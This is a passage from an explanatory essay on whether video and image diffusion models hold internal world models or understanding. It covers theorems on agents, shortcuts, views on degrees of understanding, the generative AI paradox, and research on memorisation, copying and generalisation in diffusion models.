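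Two more recent theorems concern agents that cope with change. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that makes a decision from partial observations and receives a score. Someone then intervenes on the environment, for example by moving an object, and tells the agent what changed. If the agent stays close to the best possible score under every such local intervention and every mixture of them, an observer can reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment from the agent's decisions alone. The reconstruction becomes more accurate as the agent gets closer to the best score. One of the paper's examples is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already had a treatment. To judge their risks without retraining, the doctor must know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

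Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related result about agents that pursue goals. The environment has finitely many states, the agent sees all of them, and its actions change them with fixed probabilities. A goal can consist of up to n sub-goals in sequence, and the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. An observer can then estimate the probability P that an action in one state leads to another with an error of at most

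√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition that happens half the time, with δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.07 when n = 101 and about 0.02 when n = 1,001. The observer gets the estimate by offering the agent either-or goals. For example, a robot might choose between getting a sticky door open at most 40 times in 100 tries and getting it open more than 40 times. Its choice shows which it is more likely to achieve. As the observer varies the cutoff, the number at which the robot switches its choice shows how often the door opens.

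Richens and colleagues tested the method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They recovered the environment's probabilities with low average error, even though the agent failed some goals completely. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment.

### Do results about agents cover a generator?

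Richens and colleagues' theorem about goal-directed agents doesn't apply to a video generator that turns one frame into a clip, because the generator has no goals and takes no actions. Even if someone adapted the theorem, it would add little. They define a world model as an approximation of the probabilities of what comes next, and a generator that predicts frames accurately already supplies one, however it works inside. They also note that their theorem proves only that the agent's behaviour encodes a model, not that the agent uses it, for instance to plan.

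They also proved that an agent judged only on the immediate result of its next action can be optimal even if we can't learn anything about these probabilities from its choices. Sceptics can't use this result against video generators, because a generator's whole task is to predict.

The theorem by Richens and Everitt comes closer because it covers tasks in which the decision has no effect on the environment, including ordinary prediction. Denoising is roughly such a task. The denoiser's decision is its estimate of the clean clip, which doesn't alter the clip, and its score is minus the squared error. But the theorem requires near-optimal decisions under interventions on every variable in the environment. Low training loss shows only that the denoiser does well on the clips people happened to film, and a system that only observes those clips can still mistake coincidences for causes.

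For video models, the theorem supports the claim that if a generator could predict well however the scene was changed, it would have to encode a causal model of the scene. Experiments are needed to determine whether any generator can predict this well.

### Lookup tables and shortcuts

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. He described a machine whose programmers have stored every sensible conversation up to a certain length. Whatever the tester types, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins that way and prints the next line. Block concluded that the machine has no intelligence, even though it answers like an intelligent person.

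Hanoch Ben-Yami agreed in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that the machine lacks intelligence, but argued that its linguistic behaviour shows this and its inner workings are irrelevant. The disagreement matters less for video prediction, where the question is about the inner workings. A table that paired every possible first frame with a realistic continuation would predict perfectly without computing anything from the scene state, so perfect prediction doesn't logically require an internal model.

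The usual reply is that nobody could build the table. There are about 10⁹⁸⁶⁴ possible grey images of 64 by 64 pixels with 256 brightness levels. Most are noise, but the ones that look like scenes are still far too many to list. This reply works against a pure lookup table but not against the 400-entry table, which is small and blends its entries.

Shortcuts are a more realistic worry than giant tables. Training minimises the average loss, which depends mostly on common cases. If one clip in a thousand shows a glass hanging from a thin thread, a network that ignores threads does as well on the other 999 as one that notices them. The theorem about general agents has a similar limitation. Its bound allows a large relative error in the probability of a rare event, so a capable agent may not have to learn some rare transitions, as Richens and colleagues say.

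Defenders can answer that ignoring the thread raises the loss a little, so longer training on more clips should eventually remove the shortcut. That seems reasonable for shortcuts that sometimes fail in the training data. But a shortcut that never fails there doesn't raise the loss, so training doesn't push the network to drop it. Testers therefore have to look for starting frames on which the shortcut and the scene state lead to different predictions.

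### LeCun's objection to predicting pixels

The computer scientist Yann LeCun agrees that intelligent machines need internal models, but he thinks generating pixels is the wrong way to get them. Most of the detail in a video, such as the flutter of each leaf, is unpredictable and irrelevant, and a network that has to generate all of it uses much of its capacity on texture. Zidan and colleagues describe his alternative, the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), as a rival to purely generative approaches. In a JEPA, one network turns the present and the future into lists of numbers, which can omit details like the leaves, and another network predicts the future's list from the present's.

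A pixel loss weights objects by how much of the frame they fill, even when a small object matters more for prediction. A ball 10 pixels across covers at most 100 of the 65,536 pixels in a 256 by 256 frame. A network that puts the ball in the wrong place gets at most 200 pixels wrong, about 0.3 per cent of the picture, while a tree in the background might fill half of it. Sora and many other models run diffusion on compressed codes, which discard some texture, but their training loss still doesn't single out the quantities that determine what happens next.

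One reply is that diffusion avoids the blur of a network trained to make a single prediction under squared error, because the sampler produces one definite arrangement of leaves rather than an average of all the possible ones. The other is that leaving out detail has its own risks. A JEPA that turned every video into the same list of numbers would predict perfectly without learning anything, so its designers have to add something to prevent this.

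LeCun also wants more from a world model than a video generator usually provides. Zidan and colleagues report that he wants a world model to fill in missing information about the present and predict the results of imagined sequences of actions. A model that only continues a first frame can't compare the results of catching the glass and leaving it alone.

LeCun's objection is about efficiency, so it doesn't show that a pixel predictor lacks an internal model. An inefficient training objective can still produce one if the network is large enough and the clips are varied enough. But the objection does make attractive video weaker evidence of an accurate model of the scene, because most of what makes a clip attractive is texture.

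### The least a predictor has to remember

So far the argument has taken for granted that the thing a good predictor must represent is the physicist's list of positions, speeds and sizes. A field called computational mechanics gives a more careful answer. Cosma Shalizi and James Crutchfield set it out in *Computational Mechanics* (1999). Take everything a predictor has observed so far and call it a history. Two histories belong together if they give the same probabilities for everything that could come next:

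h ~ h′ if P(future | h) = P(future | h′)

Each group of matching histories is a causal state. A predictor that tracks which group the past belongs to can discard everything else about the past without predicting any worse. If it merges two groups, it will sometimes predict worse, so causal states are the least that an ideal predictor must store. *The Origins of Computational Mechanics* (2017) describes the machine built from them as a system's "unique optimal predictor of minimal size". The word "causal" can mislead, since the states are defined by what histories predict, not by what causes what.

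The two balls show how the causal state can differ from the physicist's state. Doubling both masses leaves every outgoing velocity unchanged, because the factor of two cancels. If the training clips show only such collisions between balls of varying materials, a perfect predictor needs only the ratio of the masses. Someone who searched the network for each ball's mass in kilograms might find nothing and wrongly conclude that it had no internal model. If the clips also showed the balls landing on a spring, the predictor would need the masses too, because heavier balls compress the spring further.

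Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, propose defining a shortcut as this gap, where the network keeps all it needs to predict the data but this is less than the scene state. A network that already predicts almost perfectly gains nothing from the missing distinctions, so making it larger need not help. They also claim that the causal state can only be coarser than the state of the simulator that generated the data, which is true if the history reveals the simulator's state. But if a ball has rolled behind a screen and may have stopped, the simulator has one position for it, while the predictor has to store how likely each position is. Wentworth's regulator has to store probabilities for the same reason.

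More varied data can bring the two closer together. Brodjian and colleagues extend the definition to cases where someone outside the model controls part of the future, such as the camera's viewpoint. Two histories then count as the same only if they give the same predictions for every possible next viewpoint, so the predictor has to keep information about sides of an object that are currently out of view. In a toy world of moving discs, they found that unpredictable viewpoints made a network's internal state more like the simulator's, but only when the network had to compute that state before receiving the next viewpoint. Video from moving cameras may have a similar effect.

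A video diffusion model has less need to form a compact state than the predictors in these theorems. The first frame remains available throughout sampling, so the network never has to compress it into a small memory. The network also processes all the frames together, and at low noise each frame already shows roughly where the glass is, so the denoiser can sharpen the picture without computing how the glass got there. It needs to use the first frame to predict where the glass will go only when the noise is high and the later frames show almost nothing.

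## Views on which understanding comes in degrees or is the wrong question

Sceptics and defenders of internal models mostly treat understanding as something a diffusion model has or lacks. Even specialists disagree when the question is put this way. In a 2022 survey of researchers in natural language processing, 51 per cent of the 480 respondents agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language "in some non-trivial sense", and 49 per cent disagreed. The survey did not define "non-trivial", so two people with identical expectations about machines could have given opposite answers.

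### Different modes of understanding

In *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) report that survey and suggest there may be several kinds of understanding. They say human understanding rests on concepts, compact mental models that include causes. Their example is astronomy's progress from Ptolemy's circles upon circles to Kepler's ellipses and then to Newton's gravity, which explained planetary motion concisely and by its cause. Language models instead learn an enormous number of statistical correlations.

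A model can score well on a test by relying on correlations instead of the ability the test is meant to measure. The language model BERT came close to human performance on a test in which it read an argument and chose which of two statements fitted it. Researchers later found that words such as "not" helped predict the right answer. When they changed the test to remove these cues, BERT did little better than chance.

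Mitchell and Krakauer ask whether it would still make sense to call correlations shortcuts if, on a far larger scale, they gave a machine abilities equivalent to human understanding. They suggest that such a machine could have a new mode of understanding, and mention AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. They expect statistical systems to do best where there is a lot of recorded data, and human understanding where data is scarce and the causes are clear. A video model that learned from millions of clips to predict how things fall, without any compact law, might fit their description of a statistical mode of understanding.

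Mitchell and Krakauer's proposal is hard to apply because they don't define understanding, as *Understanding Understanding* (2024) points out. Without a definition, any success could count as a new mode. *Understanding Understanding* offers a framework in which users choose the questions, the acceptable answers and the explanations they require. In *Machine understanding* (2026), Chen, Grimm and colleagues similarly treat understanding as a relation between a system and a target. Anyone who says "Sora understands physics" then needs to specify both. The system might be the denoiser alone or with its text encoder and autoencoder, and the target might be falling crockery or all of mechanics. A model could understand one target well and another hardly at all.

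### Concepts, states and principles

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, the philosophers Beckmann and Queloz (2025) describe what would count as evidence of understanding inside a network. They assume that understanding something means grasping how its parts connect, and they distinguish three tiers of understanding by the kind of connection. They discuss only language models, but similar criteria could apply to a denoiser.

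On the lowest tier, conceptual understanding, a network connects the many appearances of one thing through a feature, which is a direction in its activation space. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions of it in several languages, and most strongly only when the bridge was present. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude claimed to be the bridge. A denoiser would have a comparable concept of a cup if one feature responded to photographed, drawn and half-hidden cups but less to bowls, and if strengthening that feature made cups appear in the output. Researchers would have to find the feature in the denoiser itself, because the text encoder might be what connects "cup" with "mug".

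State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts. Some facts are fixed during training, such as which city the bridge is in. Others change as the model works. For these, Beckmann and Queloz rely on Othello-GPT, a small language model trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. It was never shown a board, but researchers could read the contents of all 64 squares from its activations. When they changed a disc's colour in this internal representation, the model produced moves that were legal only on the altered board.

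A video model that tracked a scene in this way would have an internal model. If researchers increased the speed that the network represented for a ball, the ball in the clip should arrive sooner. Reading the speed from the activations would be weaker evidence. Beckmann and Queloz consider a sceptic's objection that a classifier could find jet streams in a climate model that has no variable for them, yet nobody would say that the climate model understands jet streams. They reply in part that Othello-GPT uses its internal representation of the board to choose moves, as the edits showed.

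The highest tier is principled understanding, in which a network replaces stored cases with a procedure that covers them all. The example is a small network that learned addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 55 + 71 = 13. At first it memorised its training examples and failed on new pairs of numbers. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, its accuracy on new pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers found that it was treating numbers as angles on a circle and adding the angles.

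A video model would reach this tier for two colliding balls if it computed the outcome with something equivalent to the conservation laws. The 400-entry table of collisions would not qualify, however accurate it was within its range. Physics is also a harder test than modular addition, in which every input lies between 0 and 112. Speeds have no such upper limit, so a network might find a compact rule that works only for the speeds in its training clips. Such a rule would still show some grasp of a principle, since many textbook laws also hold only within limits.

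A network may not belong on any single tier. Beckmann and Queloz describe language models as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that run in parallel. Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59 by combining an estimate of about 92 with separate calculations of the final digits. Othello-GPT seems to rely less on its internal representation of the board near the end of a game, when simpler rules will do. In tests of logic, mechanisms that react to an argument's implausible content can override a circuit that correctly processes its form. Similarly, a video model might track the glass in the foreground but fill in the crowd behind it using learned patterns of texture. We could not tell from the model's average score which mechanism produced a given clip, and Beckmann and Queloz think this uncertainty undermines our grounds for trusting such systems.

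### The generative AI paradox

A well-known experiment compared what generators could make with what models could recognise. West and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, proposed that AI models can create things they don't understand, whereas people usually need to understand something before they can produce it at an expert level. For a task t, with generation score g and understanding score u, their hypothesis was:

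g(human, t) = g(model, t) ⇒ u(human, t) − u(model, t) > ε

If a person and a model generate equally well, the person should understand considerably better. To measure understanding, researchers had a model choose the right answer from several candidates and answer questions about generated material.

For text, they tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 datasets. On ten of these, at least one model beat people at generating answers but did worse than people at choosing them. For images, they gave the generator Midjourney 100 prompts from each of four collections and counted a success if at least one of its four pictures matched the prompt. People and image-matching models then chose between a correct picture and a wrong one. In the hard pairs, the wrong picture came from the same prompt and contained a subtle mistake. The table gives the results for these pairs, on which guessing would score 50 per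 cent.

| Source of prompts | Midjourney's success rate | People choosing | Best matching model choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 85% | 86% | 75% |
| PaintSkill | 80% | 99% | 71% |
| T2I-CompBench | 71% | 94% | 76% |
| DrawBench | 63% | 100% | 69% |

When the wrong picture came from a different prompt, people scored 100 per cent and the matching models scored 99 to 100. West and colleagues also asked 1,871 questions about generated images. People answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly, and the best model for each collection answered 85 to 93 per cent.

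These numbers are weak evidence about whether Midjourney understands its own pictures, because Midjourney did none of the choosing or answering. Versions of CLIP and OpenCLIP did the matching, and other systems answered the questions. West and colleagues also assumed, without testing it, that an average person would be worse than Midjourney at making such images. Even for text, the gap could reverse when GPT-4 had to obey strict rules, such as putting given words at given positions in a sentence. It was often better at judging whether it had obeyed the rules than at obeying them.

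A fairer test uses one model for both jobs, and researchers had already published a way to do it. Add noise to a picture, let the denoiser restore it with each candidate caption c in turn, and choose the caption that gives the smallest average error:

E ‖D(x0 + σε, σ, c) − x0‖²

A diffusion model can classify an image by testing which caption most helps it remove noise, since the right caption should help most. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* (Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2023) found that this method handled combinations of objects and properties much better than rival approaches, although it was worse at plain recognition. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Clark and Jaini, 2023) reported that diffusion models could match properties to the right objects when CLIP could not.

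Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply*, used the method to test the paradox directly. They generated pictures with three versions of Stable Diffusion from prompts such as "a parking meter left of a teddy bear", and human judges picked out the correct ones. Each model then had to match its own correct pictures to their prompts, against alternatives such as "right of". Accuracy at generating correlated with accuracy at recognising, at 0.77. The models did worse on their faulty pictures, which suggests that they weren't simply detecting which prompt had produced an image. Some samples were tiny, however. Stable Diffusion 1.5 got the positions right in only 6 of 400 pictures.

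The models did much worse on one another's pictures. Stable Diffusion 3 medium, the best generator of the three, lost 33 to 40 percentage points on colour and spatial tasks. Part of the problem was the standard test method, which failed to extract information the model had. At low noise the caption hardly affects the result, and at high noise the model paints over the original picture. When Jeong and colleagues used a small part of a benchmark's data to adjust how much each noise level counted, the same model's score on one test of matching properties to objects rose from 63 to 98 per cent.

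Newer "unified" models both describe and generate images, but *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a persistent gap between the two abilities in nine of them. This gap is often the reverse of the one in the paradox. According to *GIR-Bench* (2025), unified models often have the knowledge a picture requires but fail to use it when they generate. One suggested cause is the narrow connection in many designs between the language model and the part that generates images. *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) also found a significant gap in experiments that included teaching new facts to a model's understanding module and checking whether they appeared in its pictures. *What Generation Knows* (October 2026) described the transfer from generation to understanding as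 limited.

Later work therefore supports the claim that making and recognising are separate abilities in machines, but not that machines are generally better at making than at understanding. Neither test measures a system's internal model. A video game's physics engine, for example, has such a model but can't answer questions about the objects it simulates.

### Does the word add anything?

On a deflationary view, researchers would have nothing left to discover about whether a video model understands falling objects if they knew which scenes it predicts accurately, which quantities it represents and how it turns those quantities into pixels. Two people who accepted that whole description could disagree only about how to use the word "understand". (Beckmann and Queloz use "deflationary" for a different view, that language models have no understanding at all.) Mitchell and Krakauer report a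 related position, that intelligence and agency "are the wrong categories" for language models and that these models are more like libraries than agents.

The reply is that nobody has such a description of any large model, and people must decide whether to rely on these systems in cases that nobody has tested. Mitchell and Krakauer say that how far we can trust machines to drive cars or diagnose diseases depends on how much they understand. When we say that a glazier understands glass, we are partly predicting that she will cope with a kind of window she has never seen. Such a prediction can be wrong, as it was for BERT. Anyone who thought BERT understood arguments would have expected it to still do well without a few verbal cues, and it didn't.

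A deflationist can answer that we should then state the prediction and drop the word "understands". This is good advice for research, because the word carries assumptions based on people. A person who can paint a glass shattering on a stone floor can usually say what would happen if it fell on a cushion, so one ability is a fair guide to the other. The gaps in unified models show that this inference is unsafe for image models. "Understands" is still a useful summary of expected reliability if the speaker specifies what the model understands and in what range of cases, as Chen and colleagues encourage in their framework.

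Understanding in this functional sense is different from consciousness, or having experiences. Beckmann and Queloz define their tiers by how a network organises its computation, and none of their criteria requires experience. Mitchell and Krakauer mention understanding and consciousness separately when they describe the Eliza effect, people's tendency to see a mind behind humanlike language. They also report an argument that the two are connected in the case of a tickle, because understanding a tickle means connecting the word to a sensation, which a language model has never had. Neither paper draws any conclusion about moral status, or whether a being's interests matter for its own sake.

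## Do diffusion models copy, blend or generalise?

Sceptics claim that diffusion models copy their training images or only interpolate between them. The best mathematical support for the sceptics is that a denoiser that fit its training data perfectly would generate only training images.

### Why a perfect denoiser copies

The dataset with only two numbers, +1 and −1, shows how this happens. The probability that a noisy value x came from either number is proportional to the height at x of a bell curve centred on that number, so the best estimate of the original is

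E[x0|x] = (e^(−(x−1)²/2σ²) − e^(−(x+1)²/2σ²)) / (e^(−(x−1)²/2σ²) + e^(−(x+1)²/2σ²))

Multiplying out the squares puts the factor e^(−(x²+1)/2σ²) in every term. It cancels, which leaves the formula given earlier:

E[x0|x] = (e^(x/σ²) − e^(−x/σ²)) / (e^(x/σ²) + e^(−x/σ²)) = tanh(x/σ²)

Suppose x is 0.1. At σ = 1, x is only 1.2 times as likely to have come from +1 as from −1, and the estimate is tanh(0.1), or about 0.10. At σ = 0.2, x is about 150 times as likely to have come from +1 as from −1, and the estimate is tanh(2.5), or about 0.99.

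Now let the simple sampler described earlier start at x = 0.1 with σ = 1 and halve the noise at each step.

| Noise level σ | Sample x | Denoiser's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| 0.25 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| 0.125 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| 0.0625 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 1.00 | |

The sample ends on a training point. If it had started at −0.1, it would have ended on the other one. Only a sample at exactly 0 would stay between them.

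Images behave the same way. The perfect denoiser averages all the training images, weighting each image y in proportion to exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²). As σ shrinks, the nearest image gets almost all the weight. Kamb and Ganguli describe this as positive feedback, because moving closer to one training image increases its weight, which strengthens the pull towards it.

"Perfect" here means perfect for the training set. If the real data were all the numbers from −1 to +1, and the training set contained only −1 and +1, a denoiser that was perfect for the real data would generate numbers throughout the range. But the training loss measures errors only on the training set, so a diffusion model can produce something new only by failing to reach the minimum of that loss. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, contrast this with networks that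 label images, which can fit every training example and still label new images well.

### How much copying researchers found

Real networks do not reach the minimum, but some still copy. In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022) counted a picture as containing copied content if an object in its foreground or background also appeared in a training image, identical apart from minor changes. They used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to generate one picture from each of 9,000 random captions in its training data, then used a copy-detection network to find each picture's closest match among 12 million training images. About 170 pictures, or 1.88 per cent, had a similarity score above 0.5, and the researchers saw a significant amount of copying in this group.

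None of the generated pictures matched the image whose caption was used as the prompt. The copied material came from other images in the dataset, and sometimes only part of a picture was copied. Prompts containing the words "Canvas Wall Art Print" produced one particular sofa from the training data about a fifth of the time, though the painting varied. This is close to what the artists' lawyers meant by a collage. The search covered less than 0.6 per cent of the training data, so it probably missed many copies.

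Copying fell sharply as the training set grew. When Somepalli and colleagues trained a model on 300 photographs of celebrities, most of the faces it generated were extremely similar to training images. With 3,000 photographs, obvious copies were infrequent. With the full dataset of about 30,000, the generated faces were on average no closer to the training faces than the training faces were to one another. The researchers also found no significant copying in 100,000 pictures from a model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

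In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023, often cited as Carlini et al.) searched for the worst cases of copying. They picked the 350,000 most duplicated examples in Stable Diffusion's training data and generated 500 pictures from each caption. Different starting noise normally gives different pictures, so if at least 10 of the 500 were nearly identical, the researchers flagged them as a likely copy and compared them with the training images. They also tried to extract training images from Imagen, Google's text-to-image model, and from small models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs.

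| Model | What the researchers tried | Training images recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images | 94 by pixel distance, 109 in total |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | The 10,000 most unusual images | 0 |
| Imagen | Captions of the 1,000 most duplicated images | 23 |
| Imagen | The 500 most unusual images | 3 |
| 16 models trained on halves of CIFAR-10 | About a million pictures without prompts | 1,280 |

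The paper reports that a check by eye added 13 images to the 94, which would make 107. For Stable Diffusion, the total is about one image for every 3,200 captions, even among the captions most likely to produce copies. Most of the recovered images had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data. The three unusual Imagen images each appeared only once in Imagen's training data, so duplication isn't necessary for copying. Nasr and colleagues thought Imagen copied more because it was a larger network that had trained for longer on fewer images.

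Attacks like these need inside information. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that the CIFAR-10 result relied on access to a searchable training set and to several models trained on different parts of it. An attacker's success rate therefore shows what the weights can reproduce, but it is weak evidence of how often an ordinary prompt produces a copy.

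The evidence is enough to reject both the claim that diffusion models don't copy their training images and the claim that they only copy them. Imagen's developers had written that they "do not find overfitting to be an issue", but the recovered images show that their model could reproduce individual training examples. Nobody found a match for the large majority of pictures, however, and a sceptic who says the models only copy has to explain those. All these models date from 2022 or earlier, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current ones.

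### An influence that leaves no copied image

A network can also treat its training images differently from other images without reproducing any of them. Nasr and colleagues used how well a CIFAR-10 model denoised an image to try to tell whether that image had been in its training set. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the share of training images they could identify rose from 7 per cent to nearly 100 per cent as the model's pictures improved during training.

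Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Beyond Sample Copying*, call this kind of difference "structural memorization". The name may suggest that the model reuses the structure or parts of an image, but they mean any systematic difference in how it treats training images and unseen ones. They measured it at each noise level with

G(σ) = (L_val(σ) − L_train(σ)) / L_train(σ)

where L_train is the average squared error on training images and L_val is the error on unseen images. If the network's error is 20 per cent larger on unseen images, G is 0.2.

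In models trained on ImageNet and CIFAR, G grew with longer training, larger networks and smaller datasets. It was largest at intermediate noise levels. At low noise, most of the picture is still visible, so the network can restore it whether or not it was in the training set. At very high noise, the best estimate is an average over many training images, so having trained on one particular image hardly helps. At intermediate noise, enough of the picture remains to identify a training image but not to restore an unfamiliar one.

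Kaiser and Kollmann also took unfinished pictures partway through sampling and ran the denoiser once on each. They compared its estimates with training images and unseen images of the same class, using features from a separate image-recognition network. On average, the estimates were closer to the training images than to the unseen ones, and this bias grew with training. The estimates also grew more similar to the unseen images, so the pictures were becoming more realistic in general.

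Because of this bias, failing to find a copy is weaker evidence that the training images had no particular influence on a picture. The bias still isn't evidence that the picture is a copy. Kaiser and Kollmann measured averages over many pictures, in models that generate an image from a class label, and they say the bias's connection to copying in finished pictures is still an open question.

### Smoothing the score

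A diffusion model must fit its training data imperfectly to produce anything new, but most imperfections would only make the pictures worse. Chen (2025) argues in *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models* that neural networks tend to make one useful error, learning a smoothed version of the score.

In the two-point dataset, the perfect denoiser's estimate switches abruptly at low noise from −1 for negative x to +1 for positive x. Chen replaces the jump with a slope. Written as a denoiser, the smoothed version is

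- D(x) = −1 if x ≤ −(1 − δ)
- D(x) = x/(1 − δ) if x lies between −(1 − δ) and 1 − δ
- D(x) = +1 if x ≥ 1 − δ

Here δ sets the width of the slope and shrinks in proportion to σ. If δ = σ, for example, a sample at x = 0.1 when σ = 0.2 gets an estimate of 0.125, whereas the perfect denoiser gave 0.99. As the noise falls, the sample moves to 0.125, which was never in the training set, and stops there. A sample above 0.8 at the same noise level still ends on +1, so one model can produce both copies and new numbers.

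The smoothing comes partly from weight decay, a common training method that keeps a network's weights small. Small weights make sharp bends hard to produce. For a simple two-layer network in one dimension, Chen proved that a slope like this is close to the smoothest function that keeps the training loss below a given level. Even a large error in the middle barely affects the loss, because noisy training examples hardly ever fall there. At σ = 0.2, the midpoint is five standard deviations from both training points. In further experiments, networks learned smoothed scores even without weight decay.

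Chen explains why smoothing the score in every direction need not produce blurred images. Realistic images occupy a thin sheet, called the data manifold, inside the high-dimensional space of all possible pixel values. The perfect score changes gently in the directions that lead towards the sheet, so smoothing has little effect in those directions. Along the sheet, the score changes sharply between one training image and the next, and smoothing weakens the pull towards each image. Samples therefore still reach the sheet but can settle between the training images.

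The theory defines interpolation precisely, though mostly for data far simpler than photographs. Chen worked mainly with points spaced evenly along a line and extended the results to simple curves. A photograph can vary in thousands of ways, and the theory doesn't predict which of them a large network will treat as directions along the sheet.

### Mosaics of patches

Kamb and Ganguli attribute the novelty of the images diffusion models produce to the design of convolutional networks, which process an image by sliding small filters across it. This design restricts each output pixel to information from a limited neighbourhood of the input (locality) and forces the network to treat a pattern the same way wherever it appears (equivariance).

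The local denoiser described earlier is the best possible one under both restrictions. For each pixel, it compares the noisy patch around that pixel with every patch of the same size in the training set. A training patch p gets a weight proportional to exp(−‖x_patch − p‖²/2σ²), and the estimate for the pixel is the weighted average of the patches' central pixels. This is the perfect denoiser's formula with patches in place of whole images, so distant pixels can end up matching patches from different training images.

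Their simplest example has a training set of two images, one all black and one all white. A perfect denoiser could generate only these two. A local denoiser with patches of 3 by 3 pixels generates black-and-white patterns in which every pixel has the majority colour of its patch. Vertical stripes at least two pixels wide meet this condition, as do other patterns. An image 32 pixels wide has 16 pairs of columns, each of which can be black or white, so stripes alone give 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible images.

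Kamb and Ganguli then tested whether trained networks behave like this. They gave the formula and a network the same starting noise and compared the finished pictures pixel by pixel. They adjusted only the patch size to fit the network, and it shrank as the noise fell. They tested two standard convolutional designs, the ResNet and the U-Net, on four datasets of small images: handwritten digits, clothing, CIFAR-10 and celebrity faces. The median r², which is 1 for a perfect match, was between 0.89 and 0.96. This is strong evidence because the formula predicted individual pictures, including ones far from any training image.

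The best version of the formula depended on the data. A U-Net trained on celebrity faces matched a version in which each pixel could use only patches from its own position in the training images. Kamb and Ganguli suggest that the network came to use position because eyes and mouths appear in about the same places throughout that dataset.

The local formula fits less well for networks with attention layers, which let distant parts of an image influence each other directly. On 100 pictures from a CIFAR-10 network with attention, its median r² fell to 0.77, though the formula for a perfect denoiser did much worse, at 0.48. In the largest group of pictures, the network seemed to have formed a recognisable object from the mosaic that the local formula predicted, often separating it from a smoother background. No one has yet explained as exactly what attention adds. This limits how far the result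 extends, since Stable Diffusion and Sora both use attention and generate much larger images.

### Two networks that never saw the same face

If a network's pictures came from particular training images, two networks trained on different images should generate different pictures. Zahra Kadkhodaie, Florentin Guth, Eero Simoncelli and Stéphane Mallat tested this in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2024). They divided a collection of face photographs into sets with no image in common, trained a network on each, and ran both networks from the same starting noise. When the sets were small, each network reproduced faces from its own set. With large enough sets, the two networks generated almost the same face, which didn't resemble the images in either set.

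To explain this, Kadkhodaie and colleagues examined what the denoiser does to an image. It acts roughly like a filter that splits the noisy picture into a set of patterns, keeps the ones that probably belong to the underlying image and shrinks the rest:

D(x) ≈ Σ λ_k ⟨x, e_k⟩ e_k

Each e_k is a pattern, ⟨x, e_k⟩ measures how much of it the noisy picture contains, and λ_k is the fraction the denoiser keeps. JPEG also splits pictures into wave-like patterns, but it uses the same ones for every picture. The network's patterns are "geometry-adaptive harmonic", which means they adapt to each image, with ripples that run along its contours and fill its smooth regions. The networks used such patterns even on artificial datasets for which other patterns would have worked better, so the tendency to use them seems to come partly from the networks themselves.

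The two networks had no pictures in common, so the experiment's result is hard to explain if the model retrieves and blends specific pictures. Patch mosaics explain it more easily. Large collections of faces contain similar patches of skin, hair and eye, so two local denoisers might agree even if they were given different photographs. The agreement shows that the networks learned something general about the collection, which could be anything from the texture of hair to the layout of a face.

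### Why copying comes late in training

A fourth explanation is that engineers normally stop training on large datasets long before the model would begin to memorise images. In 2025, Tony Bonnaire and colleagues and, independently, Alessandro Favero and colleagues showed that networks generate new images for a while before they start to memorise, and that the number of training steps before memorisation starts grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. If a model trained on 2,000 images begins to copy after a certain number of steps, the same model trained on 200 million would need about 100,000 times as many.

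Proportional growth may also help explain why duplicated images are the easiest to extract. During training, the network processes an image with 100 duplicates about 100 times as often as a unique one, so it could start to copy that image while it is still learning general patterns from the rest.

Marion and Wu tested the prediction on CIFAR-10, with 2,048 to 16,384 training images and networks of 3 million to 201 million parameters. When they divided training time by the number of images, the curves for different dataset sizes lined up until memorisation began, as the theory predicts. Larger networks began to memorise sooner but made better pictures before they did. Larger datasets delayed memorisation and also improved the pictures. Simply comparing the network's size with the dataset's size can't explain all of these results.

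They use these results to criticise the whole line of research. They argue that researchers have largely explained why large diffusion models don't memorise, which is that training stops first, but not what the network learns before that point. They separate novelty, meaning that the outputs aren't copies, from fidelity, meaning that they match the real distribution of images. A generator of pure noise has perfect novelty and no fidelity, so explaining novelty alone leaves out most of what makes these models interesting. Existing theories are based on the network's size, design and training, and nobody knows how these factors combine.

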